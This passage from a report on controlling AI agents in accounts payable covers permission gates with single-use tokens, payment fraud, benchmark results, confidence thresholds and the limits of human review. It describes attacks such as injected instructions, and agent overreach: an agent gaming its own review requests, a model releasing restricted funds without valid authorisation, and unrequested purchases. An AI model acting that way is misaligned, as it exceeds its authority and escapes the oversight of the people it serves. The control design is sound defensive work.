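Gong and colleagues give the most detailed design for such a gate. They call it Authority-Inference Separation, because the component that works out what to do never holds the power to do it. Applied to a payment, it runs as follows:

1. Management approves a mandate for the agent, with a scope, a ceiling and an expiry date, and names an accountable owner.
2. The agent reads the documents and submits a structured proposal, which the researchers call a financial action intent. It states the action, amount, recipient and payment route, along with the mandate and the sources the agent used.
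3. A separate program with fixed rules checks the proposal against the mandate, the current policy, the limits and any approvals. If it cannot verify something important, it refuses or passes the case to a person.
4. The program returns either a refusal or a signed token, with a reason code in both cases. The token expires soon, works once and covers only that exact proposal.
5. The software that connects to the bank checks the token again before it pays, and marks it as used in the same step.
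6. The system confirms that the goods or services arrived and that the accounts agree. Otherwise the case stays open, with its age and the name of the person who may write it off.

The fourth and fifth steps depend on a hash, a short code that the software computes from the fields of the proposal and that changes if any field changes. In slightly simplified notation, the bank connection carries out proposal I at time t only if

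Verify(τ) = 1, Bind(τ, h(I)) = 1, t < t_exp and Unused(n) = 1

Here τ is the token, h(I) the hash of the proposal, t_exp the expiry time and n a serial number that the system accepts only once. Suppose the invoice agent gets a token to pay €4,800 to the bearings supplier, and someone replaces the account number before the payment goes out. The new proposal has a different hash, so the token no longer matches it and the payment fails. A second attempt to use the original token also fails, because the system has already recorded its serial number.

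The agent may attach its reasons for a payment. The system keeps these for diagnosis but doesn't use them in the decision. If the checking program breaks down, payments stop, so the company needs to have a manual procedure ready, with its own approvers and records. Otherwise staff will improvise one under pressure from unpaid suppliers.

The researchers also describe how a blockchain could enforce the token. They consider this most useful when several organisations need a shared record, and less useful when one company controls all the systems, as is usually the case in accounts payable.

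To test the design, they built a prototype and ran 48 fixed scenarios, twelve in each of four areas of finance: treasury, trade finance, lending and investment operations. Each area had two legitimate requests, nine attacks and one case in which a service was paid for but never delivered. They compared three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Attacks that succeeded (of 36) | Legitimate requests accepted (of 8) | Failed deliveries marked complete (of 4) |
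|---|---|---|---|
| Agent acts directly | 36 | 8 | 4 |
| Checks inside the agent's own software layer | 20 | 8 | 4 |
| Separate gate with single-use token | 0 | 8 | 0 |

The checks in the middle row are the most informative because they resemble what a company might build first. They stopped excessive amounts, assets outside the agent's scope, expired mandates and missing approvals. They let through outdated policies, injected instructions and repeated use of an approval. They also missed changes to the recipient or payment route, because those changes came after the check.

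The test did not use a language model. The researchers ran fixed inputs through ordinary code and designed the weaker arrangements without the features that would have stopped the remaining attacks. They say scores of exactly zero or 100 per cent are to be expected under these conditions. The test shows that the mechanism works as designed, but it does not estimate how often attacks would succeed in a working company. It also did not cover stolen keys, colluding staff, simultaneous requests or a compromised gate. The accountable owner, the approval of mandates and the manual procedure are proposals that the prototype records at most.

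### A breach that waits for someone else

In the first of these designs, most of the work is done before a payment that the rules allow. *A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software* (2026) shows what can happen when somebody wants a request to go ahead even though it breaks the rules. Yu, Rabhi and colleagues built an agent that answers questions about the carbon intensity of an investment portfolio and checks proposed trades against the fund's mandate. The mandate limits the portfolio's carbon intensity, its exposure to high-intensity companies and the size of any single holding.

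A language model chooses each next step, such as looking up a definition or requesting a calculation. Conventional software does everything else. When a portfolio manager submits a trade, a compliance service reruns the mandate check and clears the trade if it complies. The service stores the mandate itself, so nothing in the request can change it. It takes its figures from earlier calculations, never from the model's text. If the trade breaches the mandate and the manager requests an override, the service holds the trade. Only a person who has permission to approve overrides and did not submit the trade can release it.

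The researchers tested who could release a held trade. The service refused a portfolio manager, who lacked the permission, and the person who had submitted the trade, even though that person had the permission. It allowed a compliance officer to release the trade. Refusing the submitter matters most for separation of duties, because a system that checked only job titles would have let that person approve the trade.

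This prototype ran with a live language model. In tests, seven questions, run three times each, produced between 5 and 41 exchanges between components, and the controls activated only when a question required them. But the system was not connected to a trading system and only recorded the trades it approved. It used one model and one agent, and the tests did not include a document with hidden instructions. The researchers acknowledge that the tests show their boundaries can be enforced, but not that they work better than others. The separation also adds work, since one ordinary question about a four-company portfolio took 27 exchanges.

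Under the same rule in accounts payable, an invoice above the agent's limit would wait until someone other than its submitter approved it. The company would have to decide who counts as the submitter when an agent prepares the request on a clerk's behalf. The safest answer is to count both, so that neither can approve the invoice.

### When the duties only look separate

A rule that compares the submitter with the approver works as long as the two are independent. Suppose a company has one agent to set up suppliers, another to match invoices and a third to release payments, each with its own login. The duties look separate on an access report, but if a single orchestrator agent directs all three, one mistaken plan can lead them to create a supplier, approve its invoice and pay it. The approval gate should therefore treat the orchestrator as the party behind all three actions and block the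 payment until someone outside the workflow approves it.

KPMG's warning about agents that share a model applies even to a single misread number. If a German supplier writes "1.250" to mean 1,250 and the model reads it as 1.25, the agent that prepares the entry and the agent that reviews it may both accept the wrong figure. KPMG adds that an agent may rationalise another agent's inaccurate output, or rely on it unknowingly because checking it falls outside its own task. Using a different model for the reviewer should reduce shared errors, but a reviewer that reads the same file would still be exposed to any hidden instruction in it. A fixed rule that compares the figure with the purchase order has neither weakness.

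The third failure is the hardest to find, because each permission looks reasonable on its own. *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* (Acciarri and Sullivan, 2026) describes a technology company with agents in four business systems. When a deal closed in the sales system, one agent recorded the revenue, another bought outside services to fulfil the contract, and a third raised the sales staff's commissions. No agent had conflicting access, and every access review passed. After nine months, an internal audit found 87 deals on which the commission exceeded the margin left after the outside costs.

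Acciarri and Sullivan work for PwC, which advises on such controls, and they do not name the company, so the case is better read as an illustration than as evidence of how often this happens. The mechanism is still plausible. Each system checked its own step, and nobody was responsible for comparing the commission with the cost of the services. In accounts payable, one agent might update a supplier's bank details on request while another pays approved invoices to whatever account is on file. Both permissions are ordinary, but together they let an outsider with a convincing email redirect a payment.

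To stop this, the gate needs a record of earlier actions in the chain. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes Bounded Agents, a system that tracks a session's history and budget and rejects prohibited combinations of actions. If an agent changed a supplier's account details, a company could use such a rule to hold payments to that account until an employee confirmed the new details with the supplier. One session's history would not be enough if the change came a week before the payment, so the rule would have to track changes to the supplier's record across sessions. Acciarri and Sullivan recommend using shared identifiers to trace a transaction across systems, and reviewing duties across the whole chain instead of one system at a time.

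Delegation chains also make authority harder to withdraw. Under VERA, another system in the survey, a shared agent stays accessible as long as one independent line of authorisation remains valid. If a purchasing manager leaves and the company cancels her delegation, an agent that the finance director also authorised will keep working. This avoids needless interruptions, but in an emergency, cancelling one person's delegation may not stop the agent. Staff need a way to disable the agent's own identity, and the gate has to reject any unused tokens the agent still holds.

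## Approving invoices and releasing payments

Accounts payable, the department that pays a company's suppliers, is a good place to start with agents because staff can compare each invoice with an order and a delivery record that other people created. An agent can handle some or all of the steps from receiving the invoice to releasing the money. Each step has its own typical errors and frauds, so a control that works at one step may not work at the next.

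### Reading the invoice

The agent first extracts fields from the supplier's PDF, such as the invoice number, order number, quantities, prices, total and bank account. Its mistakes can be hard to notice because a model that can't find the total may make up a plausible figure.

COSO recommends a confidence score for each field, with a person checking any field that scores below a set level. Two people should review a new template before the tool processes it in live work. In one of COSO's examples, a procurement team used generative AI to extract discount terms from suppliers' contracts. A new template phrased the discount unusually, and the tool recorded "no discount". An error like this can last for months, because an overpaid supplier has little reason to complain. The team began flagging new templates automatically and checking accuracy across all active suppliers every quarter.

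A model can also give a wrong value a high confidence score, so the company needs checks that don't depend on the score. For example, 400 bearings at €12 each should total €4,800, so if the model misreads the price as €17, the total won't match. An IBAN, the standard European account number, contains two check digits that catch most misreadings, but they don't help if the number is for a fraudster's real account.

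### Matching the invoice to the order and delivery

The three-way match checks the invoice's price against the purchase order and its quantity against the warehouse's delivery record. It stops a supplier from charging more than the agreed price or billing for goods that never arrived. It works less well for services such as consulting, which leave no delivery record, so someone has to confirm that the consultant did the work.

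Many valid invoices differ slightly from the order because of freight or rounding, so companies set a tolerance, the largest difference they will accept without asking anyone. A percentage alone is risky because two per cent is only €96 on the bearings invoice but €10,000 on a €500,000 invoice. A company might therefore accept two per cent or €100, whichever is smaller. The shortfall of 20 bearings, worth €240, would exceed that limit. A supplier that works out the tolerance could still add €90 to each of 50 invoices and collect an extra €4,500, so the company should also track the accepted differences for each supplier.

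COSO advises companies to ask whether a task needs generative AI, since conventional automation is sometimes more reliable and less risky. A fixed rule can compare the quantities and prices, and an agent is more useful when they disagree. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) includes an agent for discrepancies between goods receipts and invoices in its list of enterprise finance agents. Such an agent might discover that the 20 missing bearings came on a second lorry, but it might also accept a supplier's email as proof of delivery. The agent should be able to collect evidence, but only the warehouse should be able to change the quantity received.

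### Finding duplicates and choosing accounts

The usual duplicate check looks for an earlier invoice with the same supplier, number and amount. It misses a second copy numbered "INV1047" instead of "INV-1047", or one entered under a different record for the same supplier. An agent can find these near matches by comparing the documents themselves, but it can also mistake rent invoices for two different months for duplicates. A fixed rule should therefore block exact duplicates, and the agent should hold near matches for a person to review. Checking invoices against the purchase order gives further protection. If an order is for 400 bearings and the supplier has already billed for all of them, a duplicate invoice would exceed the order.

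Coding means choosing the ledger account, department and period for a cost. A coding error doesn't change what the supplier receives, so nobody outside the company will report it. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes a test involving an invented law firm that had recorded $23,500 of contract lawyers' fees as an expense instead of an asset. Muse Spark 1.1, Meta's model, found a labelling problem worth $2,950 but missed the larger error and reported that the ledger needed no adjustment. It had retrieved the bills but had not opened the document that authorised the firm to recover the fees.

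A company can reduce coding errors by taking the account from the purchase order, where a buyer has already chosen it. For invoices without a purchase order, it can limit the agent to a short list of accounts for each supplier. An accountant should decide whether a large cost is an expense or an asset. Comparing actual and expected spending each month can catch some of the remaining errors.

### Getting approval

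An invoice that matches an approved order may need no further signature, but a lawyer's bill with no order needs approval from someone who can confirm the work was done and has the budget for it. An agent can find that person, assemble the documents and send reminders, but it may mistake another message for approval. In one of Benchek and colleagues' tests, Claude Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as a donor's written authorisation and released a restricted balance of $15,000.

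The control gate should accept an approval only if an authorised person has entered it in the approval system under their own login. A project manager's email saying "looks fine to me" should not count as permission to pay, though the agent may attach it as background.

### Changing bank details and releasing the money

A respondent to the annual survey by the Association for Financial Professionals, a body for corporate treasury and finance staff, described a fraudster who took over a supplier's mailbox and sent false invoices (AFP, 2026). The invoices passed every normal approval step. The fraudster also asked the company to change the supplier's bank details, and the change went into the system before the treasury department could confirm it.

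Another company did try to confirm a change of bank details, but its staff called the telephone number in the fraudster's email. The company lost nothing, but only by chance. The new details didn't save correctly, so the first payment went to the real account. When the fraudster demanded another payment, the company sent a wire transfer, which came back because the fraudulent account couldn't receive wires.

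An agent can notice that a request to change a supplier's bank details comes from a new email address and open a case. It shouldn't edit the details, and it shouldn't confirm them by replying to the email, because a fraudster may be reading the replies. An employee should confirm the request by calling a number the company had on file before the request arrived, and a second employee should approve the change.

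In the final step, the agent can gather the invoices that are due and prepare a payment file for the bank. Someone could alter an account number or add a payment after approval, so just before release the software should compare the number of payments, their total and each account with the approved invoices. A single-use token for each payment prevents the agent from paying twice if it retries when the bank is slow to respond. A daily limit caps the loss if all these checks fail.

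### How common payment fraud is

In AFP's survey of 465 corporate professionals in January 2026, 76 per cent said their organisations had experienced attempted or actual payment fraud in 2025. The figure was 81 per cent for organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion and 67 per cent for smaller ones.

In AFP's chart, 74 per cent of organisations that experienced fraud in 2025 reported business email compromise, in which a fraudster uses email to pose as a supplier or executive. That is about 56 per cent of all respondents. Nacha's *Business Email Compromise Attempts Rose Sharply in 2025, Report Finds* (2026) describes the 74 per cent, up from 63 per cent in 2024, as a share of organisations, not only of those that experienced fraud. Among organisations that experienced fraud, 33 per cent reported altered payment instructions, 26 per cent reported invoice fraud and only 3 per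 cent reported fraud by an insider.

Thirty per cent of the organisations that experienced fraud recovered more than three-quarters of what they lost, but 20 per cent recovered nothing. The survey counts organisations that saw at least one attempt, so it does not measure the share of invoices that are false or whether agents make fraud more likely. It found that many attempts arrive by email, which is also how invoice agents receive much of their work.

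### Posting without a reviewer

COSO gives an example of a reconciliation agent that posts an entry without human review only if its match confidence is above a validated threshold and the case breaks no policy. The agent sends all other cases to a queue, with enough information for a person to decide. Any change to the threshold needs approval from more than one party and a record of the evidence. After a change, staff check a sample of postings and keep monitoring the model's behaviour for changes.

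To validate a threshold, a company can run the agent on past invoices that staff have checked and count the errors at each score. The company shouldn't assume that a score of 0.95 means a 95 per cent chance of being right. The table shows invented results for 10,000 invoices a month.

| Lowest score for automatic posting | Posted automatically | Posted wrongly | Left for staff |
|---|---|---|---|
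| 0.98 | 6,000 | 6 | 4,000 |
| 0.95 | 7,500 | 15 | 2,500 |
| 0.90 | 8,800 | 53 | 1,200 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 adds 1,300 automatic postings, of which 38, or almost 3 per cent, are wrong. Across all automatic postings at 0.90, the error rate is only 0.6 per cent. The people approving the change need to see both rates.

COSO names threshold creep, the gradual loosening of such limits, as a risk but doesn't describe how it develops. A likely route starts with a month-end backlog. The payables manager asks for a slightly lower threshold, the queue shrinks and nobody restores the old threshold. A few months later, the new level becomes the starting point for another small reduction. Tolerances for price and quantity can loosen in the same way.

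Several approvers can still weaken invoice review gradually if they compare each requested reduction only with the previous setting. They should compare it with the level of review the company first validated, and temporary reductions should expire automatically. The payables manager benefits from a shorter queue, so they shouldn't be able to approve a reduction alone.

The same effect can occur even if nobody changes the threshold. If a vendor updates the model and the new version gives higher scores, more invoices will pass the 0.95 threshold even if the readings are no better. COSO suggests watching for shifts in the distribution of scores. A company should also track the percentage of invoices that the agent posts alone, and retest the threshold if that percentage rises without explanation.

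### How well models do accounting work

APEX-Accounting, published by Benchek and colleagues in July 2026, is one of the more detailed recent tests of AI models on accounting work. Mercor built it with Ramp, which sells an accounting agent. The benchmark has 160 tasks set in ten invented companies, each with an accounting system, spreadsheets, PDFs and other files. Accounting experts wrote the tasks and the marking criteria, and nine models attempted each task eight times. Another model marked the attempts. In a trial, its marks matched the majority view of human experts on 97.1 per cent of the criteria.

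The table shows the average percentage of criteria that the four leading models met. Data entry includes posting suppliers' bills and invoices, and reconciliation means comparing two sources and explaining the differences.

| Model | All tasks | Data entry | Reconciliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.4% | 58.6% | 59.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 52.6% | 57.9% | 52.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.5% | 52.4% | 55.3% |
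| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.0% | 48.7% | 53.2% |

Consistency was much lower. Muse Spark 1.1 got 21.5 per cent of tasks completely right at least once in eight attempts, the best result of any model, but no model got more than 2.6 per cent right all eight times. Getting all eight right is a demanding measure, since a model with a 90 per cent chance of success on each attempt would succeed eight times in a row only 43 per cent of the time. But a payables department needs this consistency because it handles the same sorts of invoice every month.

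The researchers also classified 74 failures by the three leading models. Reasoning errors caused 59 to 79 per cent of each model's failures, and none came from misusing a software tool. The models often found the right documents but then applied the wrong rule or dropped a correct figure. Running the models in software that validated their tool calls and blocked repeated ones raised the average score by only 1.2 percentage points. A company should therefore check the agent's result against independent records, because a correctly formatted request to the ledger can still contain the wrong entry.

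These scores don't give an error rate for ordinary invoices. The researchers chose tasks from sets on which three earlier models had done badly, and data-entry tasks required eight files on average. The clean bearings invoice is far easier than that. The test also left out tasks that call for human input, although an agent at work could hold a doubtful invoice and ask someone about it. But it also excluded work in several currencies, which many payables departments handle daily. The nine models did not include GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released later.

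Results from software vendors look better, particularly for coding transactions. Digits' *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants* reports that leading models classified 2,000 transactions from four businesses more accurately than outsourced accountants did. Digits sells a competing system that it says has led all of the company's own benchmarks, so these results need independent confirmation.

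DualEntry, another vendor, tested AI models on 101 accounting questions. Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting* reports that the best of 19 models answered 77.3 per cent correctly. By late August 2026, the best of 42 models had reached 84.2 per cent, according to DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting* (2026). An article in ERP News puts accuracy above 90 per cent for classifying transactions and preparing journal entries, but much lower for the month-end close. DualEntry's *AI Still Fails One-Third of Real Accounting Tasks* shows that only 13 of the questions concerned accounts payable, so one answer changes a model's accounts payable score by almost eight percentage points.

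An older test, AccountingBench, followed a company's books over time. Penrose built it in 2025 from a year of financial data from a real software company. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)*, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1 per cent of human accountants' after the first month's close, but the researchers were less positive about later months. Each monthly close starts from the previous month's balances, so an uncorrected error can carry forward.

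Overall, the results support using agents to read invoices and suggest accounts, but give much less support for letting them resolve difficult discrepancies and post the outcome without human review.

### When a payables agent falls under ICFR

For a US public company, an agent that posts invoices will usually fall within internal control over financial reporting, because it records transactions. An agent that only checks for duplicates will usually fall within it too, if management counts that check as a financial control. An agent that only drafts reminders to suppliers will usually fall outside it. Whether an agent is covered depends on more than the size of a single invoice, because small invoices add up. If the average invoice is €500, the 8,800 automatic postings in the earlier example total €4.4 million a month.

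How much evidence the company needs depends on whether management relies, in COSO's sense, on the agent's matches. If management does, the evidence should include the test results for the posting threshold.

Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) staff have applied existing rules to this work. *SEC Cautions Companies on Risks AI Poses to Financial Reporting* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that in June 2025 Anita Doutt, then an acting deputy chief accountant, named risk assessment and the ability to retrace an algorithm's steps as key safeguards. EY (2025) reports that SEC staff said that December that companies need a governance structure with the right expertise, and that auditors should consider companies' use of AI when assessing risk.

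On June 4, 2026, SEC deputy chief accountant Michal Dusza said that AI was changing too quickly for prescriptive guidance and that the staff would probably issue reminders and questions within a few months (Ho, 2026, *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting*). He asked whether management knows which AI its service providers use and what assurance they give about it. He also asked how companies control the data AI uses, and how often they update their risk assessments now that employees at all levels can introduce new tools. A payables department could face all these questions if a vendor's update added an agent to its invoice software.

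The reminders appear to date from December 3, 2026. The statement by SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl is subtitled "The Guiding Principles Still Hold" (Newsroom America, *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence*, 2026). In line with an executive order, the SEC now uses "Super Intelligence" for what most people call AI (National Law Review, *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities*, 2026).

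*SEC'den yapay zeka uyarısı* (2026), an article in the Turkish newspaper Sabah, reports that companies mostly use AI for accounting research and document review, though some have begun to build it into the financial close, consolidation and internal control. The SEC statement it covers warns that opaque AI systems can carry different risks from traditional IT, but says existing laws and control frameworks still apply. Management remains responsible for the financial statements and cannot transfer that responsibility to a technology supplier. A company therefore cannot excuse a wrong posting by citing its vendor's certificate, and it still has to work out with its auditor how many of an agent's postings people should check.

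The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US public companies, has addressed AI in speeches. PCAOB's *Artificial Intelligence and Cryptocurrency* cites reports that companies use generative AI to gather information for journal entries, and raises the question of how to keep a human in the loop. The PCAOB (2025) also published a speech favouring proportionate, risk-based regulation. In November 2025, board member Christina Ho said the PCAOB had fallen behind and that audit firms needed clear, principle-based guidance, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025). Speeches don't bind auditors as standards do, so a company should agree with its auditor on what evidence the audit will need. It should do this before an agent starts posting entries, while it can still change what the system records.

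### Checking every invoice

The best argument for agents in accounts payable is that they can check every invoice, while people often have time for only a sample. This matters most for rare problems. If 10 of 10,000 invoices are duplicates, a clerk who checks a random 5 per cent will see an average of 0.5 duplicates. An agent can compare each invoice with all the earlier ones.

Full coverage also means that a fault in the agent can affect every invoice of a certain kind. Suppose the agent misses a discount worth €40 on each of a supplier's 300 monthly invoices. The company overpays €12,000 a month, and each payment looks normal. Several clerks would probably not all make the same mistake. A random check of 50 of the month's 10,000 invoices has about a 78 per cent chance of including at least one of the 300, but the reviewer will find the error only by checking the invoice against the contract,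 because the agent's own record will show that no discount applies.

People and agents are therefore good at finding different errors, and a company can use both without giving the agent full power to pay. Wrongly holding a valid invoice usually delays payment and annoys the supplier, while paying a false one can lose the company the whole amount. So an agent can have broad authority to hold invoices and much narrower authority to release them, limited to the kinds it has handled well in tests. Wrong holds still add work for staff. If the agent wrongly holds one in ten of 10,000 invoices a month, staff will have 1,000 extra cases to review.

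## Sending exceptions to people, and what reviewers catch

Staff review the invoices an agent holds, but the ones it passes usually go straight to payment without anyone seeing them. Routing, the sorting of cases into these two groups, is therefore a control in its own right. COSO lists undetected exceptions among the key risks of automated transaction processing.

Suppose a company receives 10,000 invoices a month, of which 300 are wrong. The agent flags 800 for review, including 240 of the wrong ones. Reviewers catch 70 per cent of those 240, which is 168, and approve the other 72 by mistake. The agent does not flag the remaining 60, so 132 wrong invoices get through. At 12 minutes a case, reviewing all 800 takes 160 hours a month, roughly one full-time job.

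Better reviewers could reduce the 72 errors missed in review, but not the 60 on invoices the agent didn't flag. The company may not know about those 60, because its review records cover only flagged invoices. The records would show the same 168 corrections if the agent had missed 600 errors.

### Choosing which cases people see

A company can send cases to reviewers by fixed rules, by the agent's confidence, by value or at random. Fixed rules, such as a hold on payments after a supplier's bank details change, are predictable but catch only the problems their author thought of.

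A confidence threshold can catch a smudged total or an unfamiliar layout that no rule covers, but it misses errors the model makes with high confidence.

With value bands, people review every invoice above a certain amount, such as €25,000. If 150 of the 10,000 invoices are that large, reviewing them takes 30 hours and focuses staff time on the invoices where a single mistake costs most. As with price tolerances, though, small errors still add up, and a fraudster can bill just below the limit.

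Random selection takes a sample of the cases that no other method flagged. Most of the sample will be fine, so this is an inefficient way to catch errors, but it lets the company estimate how many errors the other methods have missed.

Most companies will need a mixture of ways to select cases for review, and the agent shouldn't control the selection. KPMG warns that agents focused on completing a task may exploit loopholes. An agent that decides when to ask for review could finish more cases by asking less often. The agent can supply its score, but the control gate should determine where the case goes.

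COSO recommends simulating routing changes before they go live and telling people why a case was sent where it was. It also recommends expiry dates for rules that suppress alerts. Without an expiry date, an instruction to ignore a supplier's freight charges during a port strike could still be in force two years later.

### Whether the scores match reality

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its actual accuracy, so that it gets about 95 per cent of the invoices it scores at 0.95 right. A company can check this on the same past invoices it uses to validate its posting threshold. The table compares the errors the scores predict with the actual errors in three bands of the 10,000 invoices, using invented scores and a review threshold of 0.97.

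| Score | Average score | Invoices | Errors predicted | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 or more | 0.999 | 8,000 | 8 | 20 |
| 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.985 | 1,200 | 18 | 40 |
| Below 0.97 (flagged) | 0.850 | 800 | 120 | 240 |

A common summary measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |a_b − c_b|

For each band b, n_b is the number of invoices, a_b the share that are right and c_b the average score. N is the total number of invoices. Here the ECE is (12 + 22 + 120) / 10,000, or about 1.5 percentage points. The model makes 300 errors, although its scores predict 146. The ECE is still low because 8,000 easy invoices dominate the average, so a company should examine the bands near its threshold separately.

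These scores are still useful for sorting. The error rate rises from 0.25 per cent in the top band to 3.3 per cent in the middle and 30 per cent at the bottom, so the threshold does send the riskiest invoices to people. Poor calibration matters when a manager takes an average score of 0.985 to mean 1.5 errors per hundred and so loosens the threshold.

Calibration can also differ between document types. In one of COSO's cases, a legal team used generative AI to find termination clauses in supplier contracts. The AI was accurate on clean PDFs but much less accurate on scanned faxes, so a single accuracy figure for both would have misled the team. The team added a step to identify the document type and sent low-confidence faxes to people. Later, a vendor updated the software that turns scanned images into text, and accuracy fell again. Quarterly monitoring caught the problem, and the team reversed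 the update within 24 hours.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) measured how much a confidence threshold helps in a different task. A language model classified software tools by what they could do, such as spending money or deleting files, and a simulated rule then blocked one category. The system failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly stopped 4 per cent of the others. Sending low-confidence results to a person cut the misses to 11 per cent but raised the unnecessary interruptions to 7 per cent. Only 3 of the 120 tools scored below the threshold, and most of the mistakes were on tools that scored above it.

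Repeating the work can expose some errors that a score doesn't. When Yan had the model classify ten difficult tools ten times each, five got different action labels on different runs, while ten clear tools got the same labels every time. A company could have the agent read an invoice twice and flag any differences between the two readings, but this would miss mistakes the model makes every time.

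### Moving the threshold

A stricter threshold sends more invoices to people. The next table shows what might happen in the example if reviewers always caught 70 per cent of the errors sent to them.

| Invoices flagged | Wrong ones among them | Caught | Wrong invoices that get through | Review hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 180 | 126 | 174 | 80 |
| 800 | 240 | 168 | 132 | 160 |
| 1,600 | 270 | 189 | 111 | 320 |
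| 10,000 | 300 | 210 | 90 | 2,000 |

Flagging 800 invoices instead of 400 takes 80 more hours of review and catches 42 more errors, or about two hours per error. Flagging 1,600 instead of 800 takes another 160 hours and catches only 21 more, at nearly eight hours each, because the agent has already flagged most of the suspicious invoices. Even if people reviewed every invoice, 90 wrong ones would still get through.

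The catch rate probably won't stay at 70 per cent either. In a queue of 800 flagged invoices, 30 per cent are wrong, but in a queue of 1,600 only 17 per cent are. Reviewers who approve five invoices out of six may come to expect that the next one is fine. If their catch rate fell below about 62 per cent, they would catch fewer errors in the longer queue than in the shorter one, at twice the review cost.

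Improving the review may be cheaper than enlarging the queue. If the company kept the queue at 800 and raised the catch rate to 80 per cent, reviewers would catch 192 errors, slightly more than if the company doubled the queue.

### When the queue outgrows the staff

Suppose the reviewers have 130 hours a month instead of 160. At 12 minutes a case they can finish 650 invoices, so 150 are left over every month. If the leftovers resemble the rest of the queue, about 105 are valid invoices from suppliers waiting to be paid. After six months the backlog is 900 invoices, or about six weeks' work.

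The reviewers could also keep up by spending less than ten minutes on each case. The company would then see no sign of trouble unless it checked the quality of their decisions. If the catch rate fell to 60 per cent, 156 wrong invoices would get through each month instead of 132.

COSO suggests service-level agreements for exception queues, which set a target time for clearing each case. A target exposes delays but also encourages reviewers to rush, so the company should also limit how many cases one person reviews in a day. When the queue holds more cases than reviewers can handle within that limit, the company should add staff or narrow the agent's work. An invoice whose review is overdue should stay on hold or go to a manager. If the system releases it when a timer runs out, a supplier can get paid without review because the queue is backed up.

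### Whether reviewers correct the AI or follow it

The 70 per cent in the example is an assumption, and experiments on human review give reasons to doubt that a company can rely on it. In the largest experiment considered here, *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the United States to choose job candidates for 16 occupations. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. Two white men and two Black, Asian or Hispanic men were similarly qualified, and the fifth candidate clearly lacked the qualifications.

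Participants did one round without help and three with recommendations that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had set those recommendations in advance to be neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. They based the moderate bias on how three real language models ranked such CVs. Because participants picked three of the four qualified candidates, they had to favour one group, and the researchers measured how often they chose two white candidates and one other. These are the results for high-status jobs:

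| Recommendation | AI favoured white candidates | People favoured white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% |
| Neutral | 50% | 48.8% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90.4% |
| Moderate bias towards other candidates | 26.3% | 25.0% |
| Severe bias towards other candidates | 0% | 9.3% |

When the AI's bias was moderate, people's choices did not differ significantly from its recommendations. When the bias was severe, people resisted a little but still followed the recommendations about nine times in ten. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor changed their choices in some conditions, so doubting the AI did not reliably protect people from its bias. Hiring experience made no significant difference in an exploratory analysis.

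The researchers kept only rounds in which participants were paying enough attention to avoid the unqualified candidate. This excluded 345 of 2,300 rounds, or 15 per cent. They also dropped other rounds because of an error in the recommendations, leaving 1,526.

The experiment is limited evidence about reviewers in general. The participants were online volunteers, not recruiters protecting a company's reputation. In University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), senior author Aylin Caliskan explains that researchers can rarely get real hiring data. The four main candidates were also equally good, so following the AI never meant choosing a worse one. A clerk can find the right price for an invoice by checking the order, so the result is little evidence of how many wrong invoices a clerk would catch. It is much more worrying for ranked CVs, because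 each choice can look reasonable while the choices together favour one group.

The same university article says that bias fell by 13 per cent when participants first took a test of unconscious associations. Employers should be careful with that figure because, although Wilson and colleagues found that task order mattered overall, none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

A more promising idea is to have recruiters judge the CVs before they see the AI's ranking. People are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its decision before forming their own, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper that reviews earlier research. Wilson's participants were even-handed when they worked without AI recommendations, but the experiment did not test whether they would have kept to their own judgement of the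 same CVs after seeing a recommendation.

Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, which discusses the same experiment, reports similar findings from studies of emotion perception and medical diagnosis. It argues that rules calling for a human in the loop don't deal with the problem.

### What people approve when an agent asks

Yan also ran an experiment on approvals with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an AI assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks the person had set. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions, went beyond those tasks.

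The first group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model let some actions through and sent the rest to the person. The third group wrote rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Arrangement | Approval requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
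| Person decides every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Model decides which to send | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| Person writes rules first | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

The middle row shows routing and review separately. The model sent all seven unrequested actions for human review, but people approved 46 per cent of them. If the payables reviewers did only this well, they would catch about 129 of the 240 flagged errors instead of 168.

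That comparison is rough, because some participants may have wanted the lounge pass. No real money was at stake, and the study is a single-author preprint. Approval also depended heavily on the action. When people decided on every action, 88 per cent approved an unrequested call to the airport, but only 21 per cent approved a public post saying the user was travelling. A payables reviewer may similarly notice a new bank account and overlook a missing discount.

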